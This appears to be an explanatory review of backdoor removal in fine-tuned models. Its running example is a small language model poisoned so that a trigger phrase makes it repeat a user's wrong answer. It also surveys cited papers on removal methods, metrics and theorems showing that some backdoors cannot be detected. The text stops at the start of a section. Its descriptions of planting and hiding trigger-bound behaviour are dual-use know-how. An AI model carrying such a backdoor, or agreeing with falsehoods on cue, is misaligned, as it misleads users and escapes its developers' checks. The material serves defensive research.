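# Can trigger-bound behaviour be separated from capabilities learned alongside it?

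## Backdoors, shared fine-tunes and what separation means

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A trigger can be a phrase, a patch of pixels or a context such as a date at the start of a prompt. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing seldom reveals the backdoor. The first two backdoor attacks appeared in 2017, and the first defences followed a year later. The literature has grown quickly since. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers proposing defences, nearly all from the leading AI and security conferences.

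The best-studied way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered examples to the training data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes both the input and the answer, while in a clean-label attack, they add the trigger to the input and leave the answer correct.

Fine-tuning means training a model further, on a comparatively small set of examples, to give it a skill or manner it lacked. This gives attackers an opening because developers often fine-tune on data they did not write, or download a model that somebody else has fine-tuned and never see the data. If part of that data is poisoned, a single training run, called a shared fine-tune, teaches the model both the skill its developer wanted and a trigger-bound behaviour. The skill makes the model worth keeping, but the behaviour makes it unsafe. Whether a defender can remove the behaviour and keep the skill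 depends partly on what counts as removing and keeping, which researchers have defined in several ways.

### A worked example

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a skill and a backdoor together into SmolLM2, an open language model with about 360 million parameters. The skill was answering questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito, the model should still answer Lima. In one training example in eight, however, a set phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the target answer repeated the user's guess, right or wrong. After training, the model answers Lima to the example question without the phrase and Quito with it.

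The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, which here is repeating the user's wrong guess. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. Khilar measured each on a separate set of 96 prompts. Over 17 backdoored models, the attack success rate averaged 1.00 and clean accuracy averaged 0.87. An owner who never typed the trigger phrase would see a model that gets about seven in eight capitals right.

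Training produces both results by lowering a single quantity, the loss, which measures how far the model's answers fall from the target answers. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write the loss as the average error on clean examples plus the average error on poisoned ones. Each training step adjusts the same weights to reduce this total, and leaves no record of which adjustment reduced which error. In the capital-city case, the two behaviours probably also share much of their computation, since the model has to identify the user's guess whether it then ignores or repeats it.

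Khilar tried three ways of removing backdoors. The first, which most practitioners would try, was one more pass through clean training data. It left clean accuracy at 0.87 and attack success at 0.99. The second used a task vector, which is a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before. Khilar computed the vector for agreeing with users in general and subtracted it from the backdoored model. This cut attack success to 0.03, but clean accuracy fell by twenty points, to 0.67. Subtracting half the vector left attack success at 0.55 and clean accuracy at 0.82. The third method, a narrower edit aimed at one word of the trigger that Khilar had recovered from the weights, worked much better. With it, 14 of the 17 models lost the backdoor and stayed within five points of their earlier accuracy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the method and on what the defender knows.

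### Three conditions

A repaired model counts as separated, in the sense used from here on, if it meets three conditions:

1. It answers triggered inputs as if the trigger were absent.
2. Its ordinary outputs, on inputs without the trigger, stay the same.
3. It keeps the skill gained in the fine-tune.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give the conditions on outputs a formal statement. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the backdoored model gives response y to prompt x, p′ for the same probability in the repaired model, and τ(x) for the prompt with the trigger inserted. The defender then wants

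p′( · | τ(x)) ≈ p( · | x)  and  p′( · | x) ≈ p( · | x).

Both formulas have the same right-hand side because the repaired model should respond to triggered and untriggered prompts alike as the backdoored model does without the trigger. In the capital-city case, it should answer Lima whether or not the prompt contains the phrase, in much the same words the backdoored model uses when the phrase is absent.

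A trigger can still affect a model's answers when the attack success rate is low. Chapagain and colleagues explain why using gradient ascent, a common removal method that reverses training on the poisoned examples to raise the model's error on them. Each step lowers the score of the attacker's chosen answer and raises the scores of all the others, without favouring the correct one. The capital-city model might therefore learn to answer Bogotá whenever the phrase appears. Its attack success rate would be zero because it no longer repeats the user's guess, but the phrase would still determine its answer, which researchers call trigger shifting.

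The remedy is to compare the full range of answers with and without the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues do so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any answer can differ between the two cases by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the divergence is 0.02, adding the trigger moves the probability of "Lima" by no more than ten percentage points. This bound applies only to inputs and triggers on which the divergence is that small, and Chapagain and colleagues note that low divergence on the triggers at hand does not guarantee low divergence on others.

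The usual check on ordinary outputs is clean accuracy, but many published defences don't report it. Abad and colleagues found that about 48% of the defences published at AI conferences reported clean accuracy, while about 65% reported attack success. At security conferences the figures were about 39% and 80%. Average accuracy can also hide large losses in individual classes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) repaired an image classifier with 100 classes, reducing attack success to 0.05% and raising overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. In each of three repetitions, however, the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points, which gains in other classes offset.

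Studies that carefully measure attack success and clean behaviour still often don't measure whether the model keeps the newly learned skill. A repaired model that gave identical outputs on every ordinary input would keep it automatically, but researchers test for approximate agreement on a sample of prompts, and few or none of those prompts may test the skill. Kim and colleagues measured divergence on 200 untriggered prompts per attack, and capability on public benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense, science, instruction following and, for some attacks, coding. This is thorough by the field's standards, but it mostly covers abilities the models had before the poisoned fine-tune. The clean part of the poisoned training sets consisted largely of ordinary instruction-following examples, so there was little new skill to lose. Good scores on these benchmarks are some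 evidence that a model's general abilities are intact, but little evidence that it kept a specific skill a developer fine-tuned it to learn.

### The share of skill gain kept

Measuring the third condition takes one extra number, the model's accuracy on the task before the fine-tune:

share of skill gain kept = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before the fine-tune) ÷ (accuracy of the backdoored model − accuracy before the fine-tune).

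Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly before a shared fine-tune, 80% afterwards and 76% once a defender has removed the backdoor. The fine-tune added 20 points and 16 of them remain, so the share of skill gain kept is 80%. Researchers usually divide 76 by 80 instead and report that the repair kept 95% of the accuracy, but that figure includes the accuracy the model already had before the fine-tune.

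*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a vision model pre-trained on images and their captions, on three image-recognition datasets with 3% of the examples poisoned. To remove the backdoor, they subtracted an estimate of the weight change behind it, which reduced attack success to 2% or less. The table gives their accuracies for a trigger that is a small patch in the image, and the last column is calculated from those accuracies with the formula above.

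| Case | Before fine-tune (%) | Backdoored (%) | After removal (%) | Accuracy kept | Skill gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 | 80 | 76 | 95% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.46 | 88.77 | 85.61 | 96% | 88% |
| SUN397 | 61.46 | 74.43 | 70.68 | 95% | 71% |
| ImageNet-1K | 59.58 | 67.23 | 63.85 | 95% | 56% |

Removing the backdoor took away three to four points on every dataset, and the conventional figure barely changes from row to row. The gain from fine-tuning varied much more. On CIFAR-100 it was 26 points, so a loss of three is minor. On ImageNet-1K it was fewer than eight, and removal erased nearly half of it. The patch is the least favourable of the three triggers on two of these datasets. With the other two triggers, a faint overlay and a slight warping of the image, the share of the gain kept ranges from 77% to 96%.

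Much of the older work did not need this distinction because it trained small image classifiers from scratch. A classifier with ten classes starts at 10% accuracy by guessing, so nearly all of its later accuracy is gained in training. A fine-tuned model starts with whatever accuracy pre-training gave it, so its final accuracy and its gain from fine-tuning can differ much more.

The measure has three weaknesses. It is unstable when the gain is small. With 96 test prompts, as in the capital-city case, one prompt is worth about one point of accuracy, so one changed answer would move the share by about five percentage points if the fine-tune had added 20 points, and by about fifty if it had added two. The measure also requires the model's accuracy before the fine-tune, which many studies omit. Khilar does not report how well SmolLM2 knew its capitals beforehand, so readers cannot calculate how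 much of the new skill was lost with the twenty points. A share near or above 100% can also come from relearning, because many removal methods include further training on clean data, which can reteach the skill while the repair damages it. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that a fine-tuning repair raised accuracy by about two points on some image classifiers with no working backdoor, because their original training schedule had left room for improvement.

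### Three goals that go by one name

Papers use "backdoor removal" to describe at least three different goals. The most modest is to suppress the response to one trigger. A defender who knows the trigger can sometimes do this without changing the model. Khilar deleted the recovered word for each of six triggers from prompts before the model received them. Average attack success dropped from 1.00 to 0.05, and clean accuracy stayed at 0.88. This may be enough for a company that runs its own model behind its own filter. But the weights are unchanged, so the backdoor still works if anyone runs the model without the filter.

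Erasing the behaviour also requires that no other phrase bring it out, and that a little further training revive it no more readily than it would create it in a model that never had it. A repair can pass every test with the original trigger and still not meet these requirements. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which repaired models with low attack success quickly recovered the behaviour, and other work in which backdoors lay dormant after a repair until an attacker reactivated them. There is also some evidence that recognising a trigger is separable from executing the behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found this over 115 experiments on a two-step defence, in which the defender first installs a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one and then trains the harmless one away. In the capital-city case, then, a repair might stop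 the model from repeating wrong guesses but leave intact whatever in it responds to "Quartz ledger:".

The most demanding goal is to match the model that clean data alone would have produced. This is the usual standard in machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation framework for unlearning methods, compares each treated model with one retrained without the poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues use a slightly different reference, a model trained in the same way but with each poisoned example restored to its original form. The first kind of reference model has less training data, while the second learns from clean examples that the backdoored model never saw. In the capital-city case, this difference affects one example in eight.

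Matching a clean-trained twin can conflict with preserving the backdoored model's ordinary outputs, because poison can affect behaviour even without the trigger. In one set of image classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested, the backdoored models were about two points less accurate than their twins before any defence. A repair that preserved ordinary outputs perfectly would keep that deficit, so it would not match the twin. The planted behaviour may also leak. Kim and colleagues found the target response on between 1% and 2% of untriggered prompts in their backdoored language models, although their scoring looked for keywords such as "sorry" and so would have counted some innocent answers. Where leakage is real, a defender would hardly want to preserve it, so the condition on ordinary outputs should exclude it.

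A defender who had the original data, knew which examples were poisoned and had enough compute could get a clean model by retraining without those examples. Most defenders lack at least one of these, so they have to work on the finished model and can only estimate how a clean-trained model would behave.

### Three positions

Research supports three answers to the question of whether a defender can remove the behaviour and keep the skill. The first is that separation is undefined without assumptions, because the same data and trained model can be divided into "skill" and "backdoor" in more than one way. The second, which Abdelraheem and colleagues defend for CLIP models, is that training already stores the two separately inside the model, so a defender who finds the backdoor's part can subtract it. The third is that a defender can leave the two entangled and still get clean outputs, for instance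 by filtering prompts or by checking the model's words against a second model's as it writes.

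## The case that separation is undefined without assumptions

A defender who tries to remove a backdoor and keep a skill assumes that the model contains something corresponding to each. According to the first position, defining these two things requires information from outside the data and the weights, such as which input features should not affect the answer. The best-known support for this position is a theorem about unlabelled data, but it is less relevant to backdoors than it seems. An argument about natural features is closer to the defender's problem.

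### Two factors and a rotation

The theorem comes from research on disentangled representations. A representation is the list of numbers into which a model encodes an input. It is disentangled if each underlying factor of the data, such as an object's shape or position, affects its own separate set of numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that models cannot, in general, learn such representations from unlabelled data alone, though many researchers had hoped they could.

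Two factors are enough to show why. Let a stand for "task" and b for "trigger", and let the two vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Some process turns each pair (a, b) into an input that the learner sees. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b) / √2  and  v = (a − b) / √2.

Both new factors have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so u and v are independent Gaussian factors, just as a and b were. A process that starts from u and v, rotates them back and then continues as before produces the same inputs with the same frequencies, so a learner who sees only the inputs cannot tell which pair generated them. This result holds even with infinite data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning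 of Disentangled Representations*.

The choice matters once someone edits the representation. An input with a = 2 and b = 0 exercises the task and contains no trigger, and both u and v equal √2. A defender who treats u as the skill and v as the backdoor would set v to zero and leave u unchanged. The edited input then has a = 1 and b = 1, so the edit halves the task component and introduces a trigger.

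The general theorem applies to any number of factors d greater than one whose joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_d). There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, such that f(z) has the same distribution as z and yet every component of f(z) changes with every component of z almost everywhere. For Gaussian factors, f can be a rotation by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. Other maps have the same effect for other distributions, such as the uniform. Since z and f(z) can both account for the same data, a method that disentangles one must entangle the other.

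Real data are not arbitrary, and a learning method may happen to be biased towards the right account. The theorem implies that a method needs such a built-in preference, which researchers call an inductive bias, and that the data must suit it. To see how well existing biases work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the results, and the rest came from settings and random starting points. Settings that had worked on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) later extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets, and still found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

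### What changes when the defender holds the model

The theorem applies only to learners who see nothing but a stream of inputs and have no supervision. A defender has the trained weights and can compare the model's answers to any prompts. If they know the trigger, they can also run the same prompt with and without it. In the Gaussian example, such a pair changes b but not a, and each unit increase in b raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71. The defender can undo the rotation from that direction alone. Such pairs are a weak form of supervision, so the theorem does not apply to a defender who has them.

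The three conditions for separation concern the model's outputs, so they don't require disentangled internals either. Once someone has named the trigger, the conditions determine how the repaired model should answer every prompt, however tangled its weights are.

The theorem's statistical assumptions also fit triggers only loosely. It needs independent factors with a density, so they must vary continuously, but the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is either in a prompt or not. In poisoned training data, a trigger also usually comes with a particular kind of answer, so it is not independent of the rest of the example. In contrast to the theorem, a classical result shows that a learner can recover independent factors without labels if they are not Gaussian and the data mix them linearly.

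The need for a label carries over to trigger-bound behaviour. Nothing in a weight matrix marks a direction as the trigger's. The network's coordinates do not identify it either, because one can rotate the activations between two linear layers and then rotate them back without changing any output. Pairs of inputs with and without the trigger would identify it, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot make them.

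*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that extends the difficulty to a defender with the full weights, unlimited queries and unlimited computing power. The example uses functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all the others. The attacker finds out which input will serve as the trigger, starts from the function that outputs 1 on that input, and delivers one that outputs 1 on a different, randomly chosen input, so the trigger now gives 0. The defender receives this function and the trigger, but an honest function paired with a random input that gives 0 looks the same, so the defender can only guess. The attacker planted this backdoor by removing an exception, but the weights do not show whether an exception was removed or added, because that depends on which function came first.

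### Triggers and rare features

In one demonstration from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were at least somewhat realistic. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but hats also appear in some ordinary photographs, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag cats in hats.

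In their second example, nobody has tampered with the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and a model trained on it will often answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a small one to a picture of another object. By most definitions this is a backdoor, since a small addition to the input switches the answer to a class an attacker chooses. Earlier work found the same with antlers and the class "deer" in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. But a model that stopped responding to tennis balls could no longer recognise them. The unwanted behaviour and the skill are the same response, so calling part of it a backdoor requires deciding when a tennis ball should determine the answer.

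Language models present the same problem. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Peru is Quito in their novel, then asks what the capital is in chapter three. A good assistant answers Quito. The words "in my novel" make the model answer according to the user's claim, much as "Quartz ledger:" does in the capital-city case. A method that removed this effect for every phrase would also remove the model's ability to follow a fictional premise.

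How much this argument proves depends on what the defender knows. A developer who knows the trigger must still decide whether it is legitimate, but that is often easy, as when "Quartz ledger:" makes a model repeat wrong answers. The argument is stronger when the defender must search for an unknown trigger, because the search needs a criterion for what counts as one, and natural features can meet it too. Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences all rely on such a criterion, whether or not their designers say so.

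| Assumption | How a defence uses it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's activations | Discards outliers | Attacks designed so that the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a limited size or a particular shape | Looks only for triggers of that kind | Other triggers, such as the hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Looks for examples that do not help the rest | Some clean-label attacks |
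| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Combines models so that a few examples cannot change the result | Tasks that depend on rare features |

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that no detector can handle every case if the number of possible examples is infinite, though a cleverer detector might handle both the hat and the tennis ball. The detector in the paper must decide whether a training set is clean or partly poisoned. It is given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and lacks only knowledge of the attack. For every such detector, there is some clean distribution and some attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. A detector that sees only the trained model has less information, so it cannot do better.

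Detection becomes possible when the number of possible examples is finite, but the amount of data it needs grows roughly with the square root of that number. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a detector would need at least 10^3697 training examples to keep its error rate at 10% when clean and poisoned data overlap slightly. For a small table of flower measurements, about ten might be enough. If the distribution of poisoned examples is also known, detection becomes a standard statistical test between two known alternatives.

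This worst-case result guarantees that each detector fails somewhere, but the failure may involve a distribution unlike any real images or text. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors succeed in particular settings. They conclude that a defence must assume something about the attack or the data, and that designers should expect attackers to adapt to that assumption.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

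Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's own success, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature, in their sense, is any yes-or-no property of an input. Write m(k) for the average margin by which models favour the given label on examples with the feature, when exactly k other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength at k is

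s(k) = m(k + 1) − m(k),

which is the gain from one more such example. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed to the training set helps the model a good deal with that breed, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes little. The assumption is that the trigger's strength exceeds that of any other feature with the same number of examples, measured when the training set contains a fixed fraction of them.

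They give two reasons to accept it. First, when an attack is effective, m(k) is low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Second, if another feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

To apply the assumption, the researchers trained 100,000 image classifiers for each attack, each on a random half of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated, for every pair of training examples, how much including one raises the model's margin on the other. Poisoned examples reinforce each other strongly, so in a table of these effects they form a block with an unusually high total. Finding the best block exactly is intractable, so the researchers used a search that swaps examples in and out as long as the total improves.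 They ran it 1,000 times for each of several block sizes and scored every example by how often it ended up in the block. They then deleted the top-scoring tenth of the training set, or fifth in one case, and trained a new model on the rest.

They tested this on eight dirty-label and clean-label attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Without a defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. With it, they classified between 83% and 85% correctly, in every case within a point of their accuracy on clean images. The defence lowered clean accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.3 points, from about 87%. The models started at 10%, the accuracy of guessing, so they kept 96% to 98% of the clean accuracy gained in training.

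The assumption failed in one of the eight settings, a dirty-label attack on 5% of the data. Estimated strength was scored on how well it ranked poisoned examples above clean ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This setting scored 60.9, while the other seven scored 97 or more. A random half of the training set already contained so many poisoned examples that adding another had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. An added example has more effect when there are fewer poisoned examples, and training on random subsets of 30% raised the score to 99.3. However, the problem was found by comparing the estimates with the true list of poisoned examples, which a defender would not have.

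The same experiments show how much a defence's performance depends on its assumption. An earlier defence, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. In six of the eight settings, it did slightly better than the new method on both clean and triggered images. But in a clean-label setting with 10% of the data poisoned, where poisoned examples can improve accuracy on clean ones, its accuracy on triggered images was 71%, against 85% for the new method.

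Making the strongest-feature assumption also means accepting the tennis-ball objection rather than answering it. The method deletes the highest-scoring examples from any training set, even a clean one, where those examples would presumably be the ones behind some useful feature. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates are unknown. The method also needs the original training data and retrains from scratch, so it does not suit someone who has downloaded a finished model.

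### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of this concerns attackers who tamper with data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who controls the whole training process can do more. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether its classifier contains such a mechanism.

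The answer depends on what the bank can inspect. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) defines the black-box setting as one where an auditor may only submit inputs and observe outputs. In the white-box setting, the auditor also sees every weight and the training data. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure with that access can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

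Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in the black-box setting, an undetectable backdoor exists for any model. They assume only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Without the backdoor's key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ, so the backdoored model is just as accurate as the original.

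Their white-box results cover much less. They apply to two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer and random first-layer weights. One result assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, as does much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The other assumes that sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, is hard. In both cases the attacker uses the prescribed data and training method and tampers only with the random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theory has a clean standard for comparison because the distribution of those weights is known, and that a later extension to arbitrary networks relies on cryptographic tools that remain impractical.

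Goldwasser and colleagues also ask whether a backdoor survives further training. They call a network persistent if the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to that gradient, so it leaves a persistent network unchanged. They proved that every network has a counterpart of similar size that computes the same function and is persistent under every loss, and their black-box backdoors can have this property. This is less alarming for a shared fine-tune, because such a network cannot learn a new skill either, and a developer would see that fine-tuning had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors can be made persistent.

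In the black-box result, the backdoored model consists of the original classifier and an addition that takes over when it detects a valid trigger. The skill and the backdoor are therefore well defined, and whoever built the model could separate them at once. An auditor cannot find the addition by testing, but that does not make separation impossible, as these theorems are sometimes taken to show. Some backdoors can also be neutralised without being detected, and Goldwasser and colleagues give one method, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered inputs.

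A more recent theorem gives the first position better support. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m. Inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor is a secret change to the input that leaves the output almost the same when it ought to differ. Backdoored and honest networks are so close in distribution that no test, however much computing power it uses, can tell them apart with an advantage greater than about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. When n is 10,000 times m, that is about 1%.

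Honest networks of this type therefore almost always contain such input changes too, although under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The backdoored network is different because its maker knows one. A defender could make the maker's secret useless by drawing a new first layer and training again. But even the most thorough inspection of the weights would not reveal a backdoor part to cut out, since an honest network could well have had the same weights.

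Bogdanov and colleagues also weaken one of the 2022 results by showing that, in the lattice-based construction, anyone can efficiently find alterations at least as powerful as the ones the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, and an honestly trained model is just as vulnerable to such alterations.

None of these theorems covers an ordinary shared fine-tune, in which the attacker supplies some of the data and someone else runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable with white-box access, because statistical tests on a model's activations already catch many of them.

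### Conditions under which defence is possible

Christiano and colleagues use a game to study which assumptions are enough for separation. The attacker first commits to an original function f. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker must produce a function f* that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which. Because the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger, the trick of removing an existing exception no longer works.

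A defender with unlimited computing power can win this game almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family's functions can label in every possible combination.

The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from its own answers. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function under suspicion, and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. A sample of that size has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input that the attacker altered. If it includes none, the prediction reflects the original function, with an error rate of no more than about 5dε. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority prediction. If that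 differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. The strategy works because an attacker who may alter only a few inputs has to produce a function that is unusual for its family, and relearning removes the irregularity.

The guarantee is hard to use for large models. For standard families of neural networks, the VC dimension is at least on the order of the number of weights. If that holds for SmolLM2, which has 360 million weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that alter far fewer than one ordinary prompt in 360 million. The general strategy also takes exponential time. It becomes efficient for families that can be learned efficiently, but Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for logical circuits of polynomial size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. They think ordinary training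 is unlikely to produce obfuscation of that exact kind, though trained networks may well be hard to read in a looser sense.

Christiano and colleagues also found that defence is faster than learning for decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. On uniformly random inputs, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a thousand reaches any leaf that deep. A backdoor that changes the answer on very few inputs tends to need a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check how deep the suspicious input goes. They call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function arrives at its answer, and they know of few other examples.

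The guarantee depends most on the assumption that the trigger is random. It does not cover an attacker who can choose a phrase to suit a particular model.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study when data poisoning can plant a backdoor. Their answer depends on memorisation capacity, the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of classifiers can label arbitrarily while remaining correct on all real data. If this capacity is zero for the available triggers, no attack in their framework can succeed. If it is at least one, an attack exists, and the poisoned examples can be a vanishingly small share of the training set as long as there are enough of them.

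Linear classifiers illustrate both cases. Suppose the inputs have three coordinates and the third is always zero in real data. If a classifier has weights 2, −1 and 5, the third weight has no effect on real inputs. An attacker can therefore set it freely, and a trigger that changes the third coordinate will then control the answer. In general, if real data occupy s of d dimensions, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. If the data instead fill a solid region around the origin and the classifier's boundary passes through the origin, the capacity is zero, because any change to the weights would cause errors on real inputs.

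Separation is exact in the first case, because setting the third weight to zero disables the trigger and leaves every answer on real data unchanged. A defender who knows which dimensions real data use can find the spare one that the attacker exploited. A tennis ball trigger has no such dimension to remove, because tennis balls occur in the real data. Spare capacity can also exist without an unused dimension. In an example from Manoj and Blum, real data completely fill a single dimension, and the spare capacity comes from allowing classifiers to switch their answer more often than the task requires.

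They also proved that, under certain conditions, filtering enough poisoned examples out of a training set is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists backdoors, in that a solution to either problem gives a solution to the other. One condition is that the learner knows which alterations leave an input's true label unchanged, such as, perhaps, small changes to an image's pixels. A learner that knows this already has the decision about legitimacy that the hat and tennis ball examples require. For prompts, the list of such alterations would have to include adding "Quartz ledger:" but not adding "in my novel".

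## The case that skill and backdoor are already separate in the weights

To stop "Quartz ledger:" from affecting an answer, a defender has to change the weights that give it that effect. According to the second position, a poisoned fine-tune changes the weights in two nearly independent ways, one producing the skill and the other the backdoor. The main evidence comes from Abdelraheem and colleagues, who studied CLIP models using an established technique for editing models by arithmetic on their weights.

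### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that adding or subtracting a task vector can strengthen or weaken the corresponding ability. If θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights afterwards, the task vector and the edited model are

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre  and  θ_new = θ + λτ.

λ sets the direction and size of the edit. Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53. Its entry in the task vector is 0.03, so adding the vector to the original model with λ = 1 gives 0.53, while λ = −1 gives 0.47. A negative λ moves every weight in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, which usually makes the model worse at the task than it was originally.

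Ilharco and colleagues tried this on eight image-recognition tasks. Subtracting a task's vector from a large CLIP model cut its accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on the same comments eliminated toxic outputs but pushed perplexity above ten billion, making the model useless. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, which shows that the direction of the edit matters.

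### When an edit leaves other abilities alone

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identified the property that task arithmetic needs and called it weight disentanglement. A model has it if each task vector affects the model's answers only on that task's inputs. Write f(x; θ) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to input x, and take two tasks, A and B. Then f(x; θ_pre + α_A τ_A + α_B τ_B) must equal

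- f(x; θ_pre + α_A τ_A) if x is an input for task A,
- f(x; θ_pre + α_B τ_B) if x is an input for task B,
- f(x; θ_pre) if x belongs to neither.

Real models satisfy this only approximately, and the disentanglement error measures how far they fall short. For classifiers, it is the share of A's inputs on which adding τ_B changes the prediction of the model with only τ_A, plus the share of B's inputs on which adding τ_A changes the prediction of the model with only τ_B. If predictions change on 3% of A's inputs and 5% of B's, the error is 0.08, out of a maximum of 2.

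The error would be low if the effects of small weight changes roughly add up, as they do for any smooth function, and if τ_B has almost no effect on A's inputs and τ_A almost none on B's. Additivity weakens as the changes grow. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model's weights lie a fraction α of the way between those of two fine-tuned models, its internal features differ from the same mixture of the two models' features by at most α(1 − α)c‖δ‖²/2. Here ‖δ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and c limits how sharply the features curve between them. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the bound. This fits what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues observed in CLIP, where the error was very low only in a small region around the pre-trained weights. Accordingly, task arithmetic works better after short fine-tunes with small training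 steps.

### Treating the backdoor as a task

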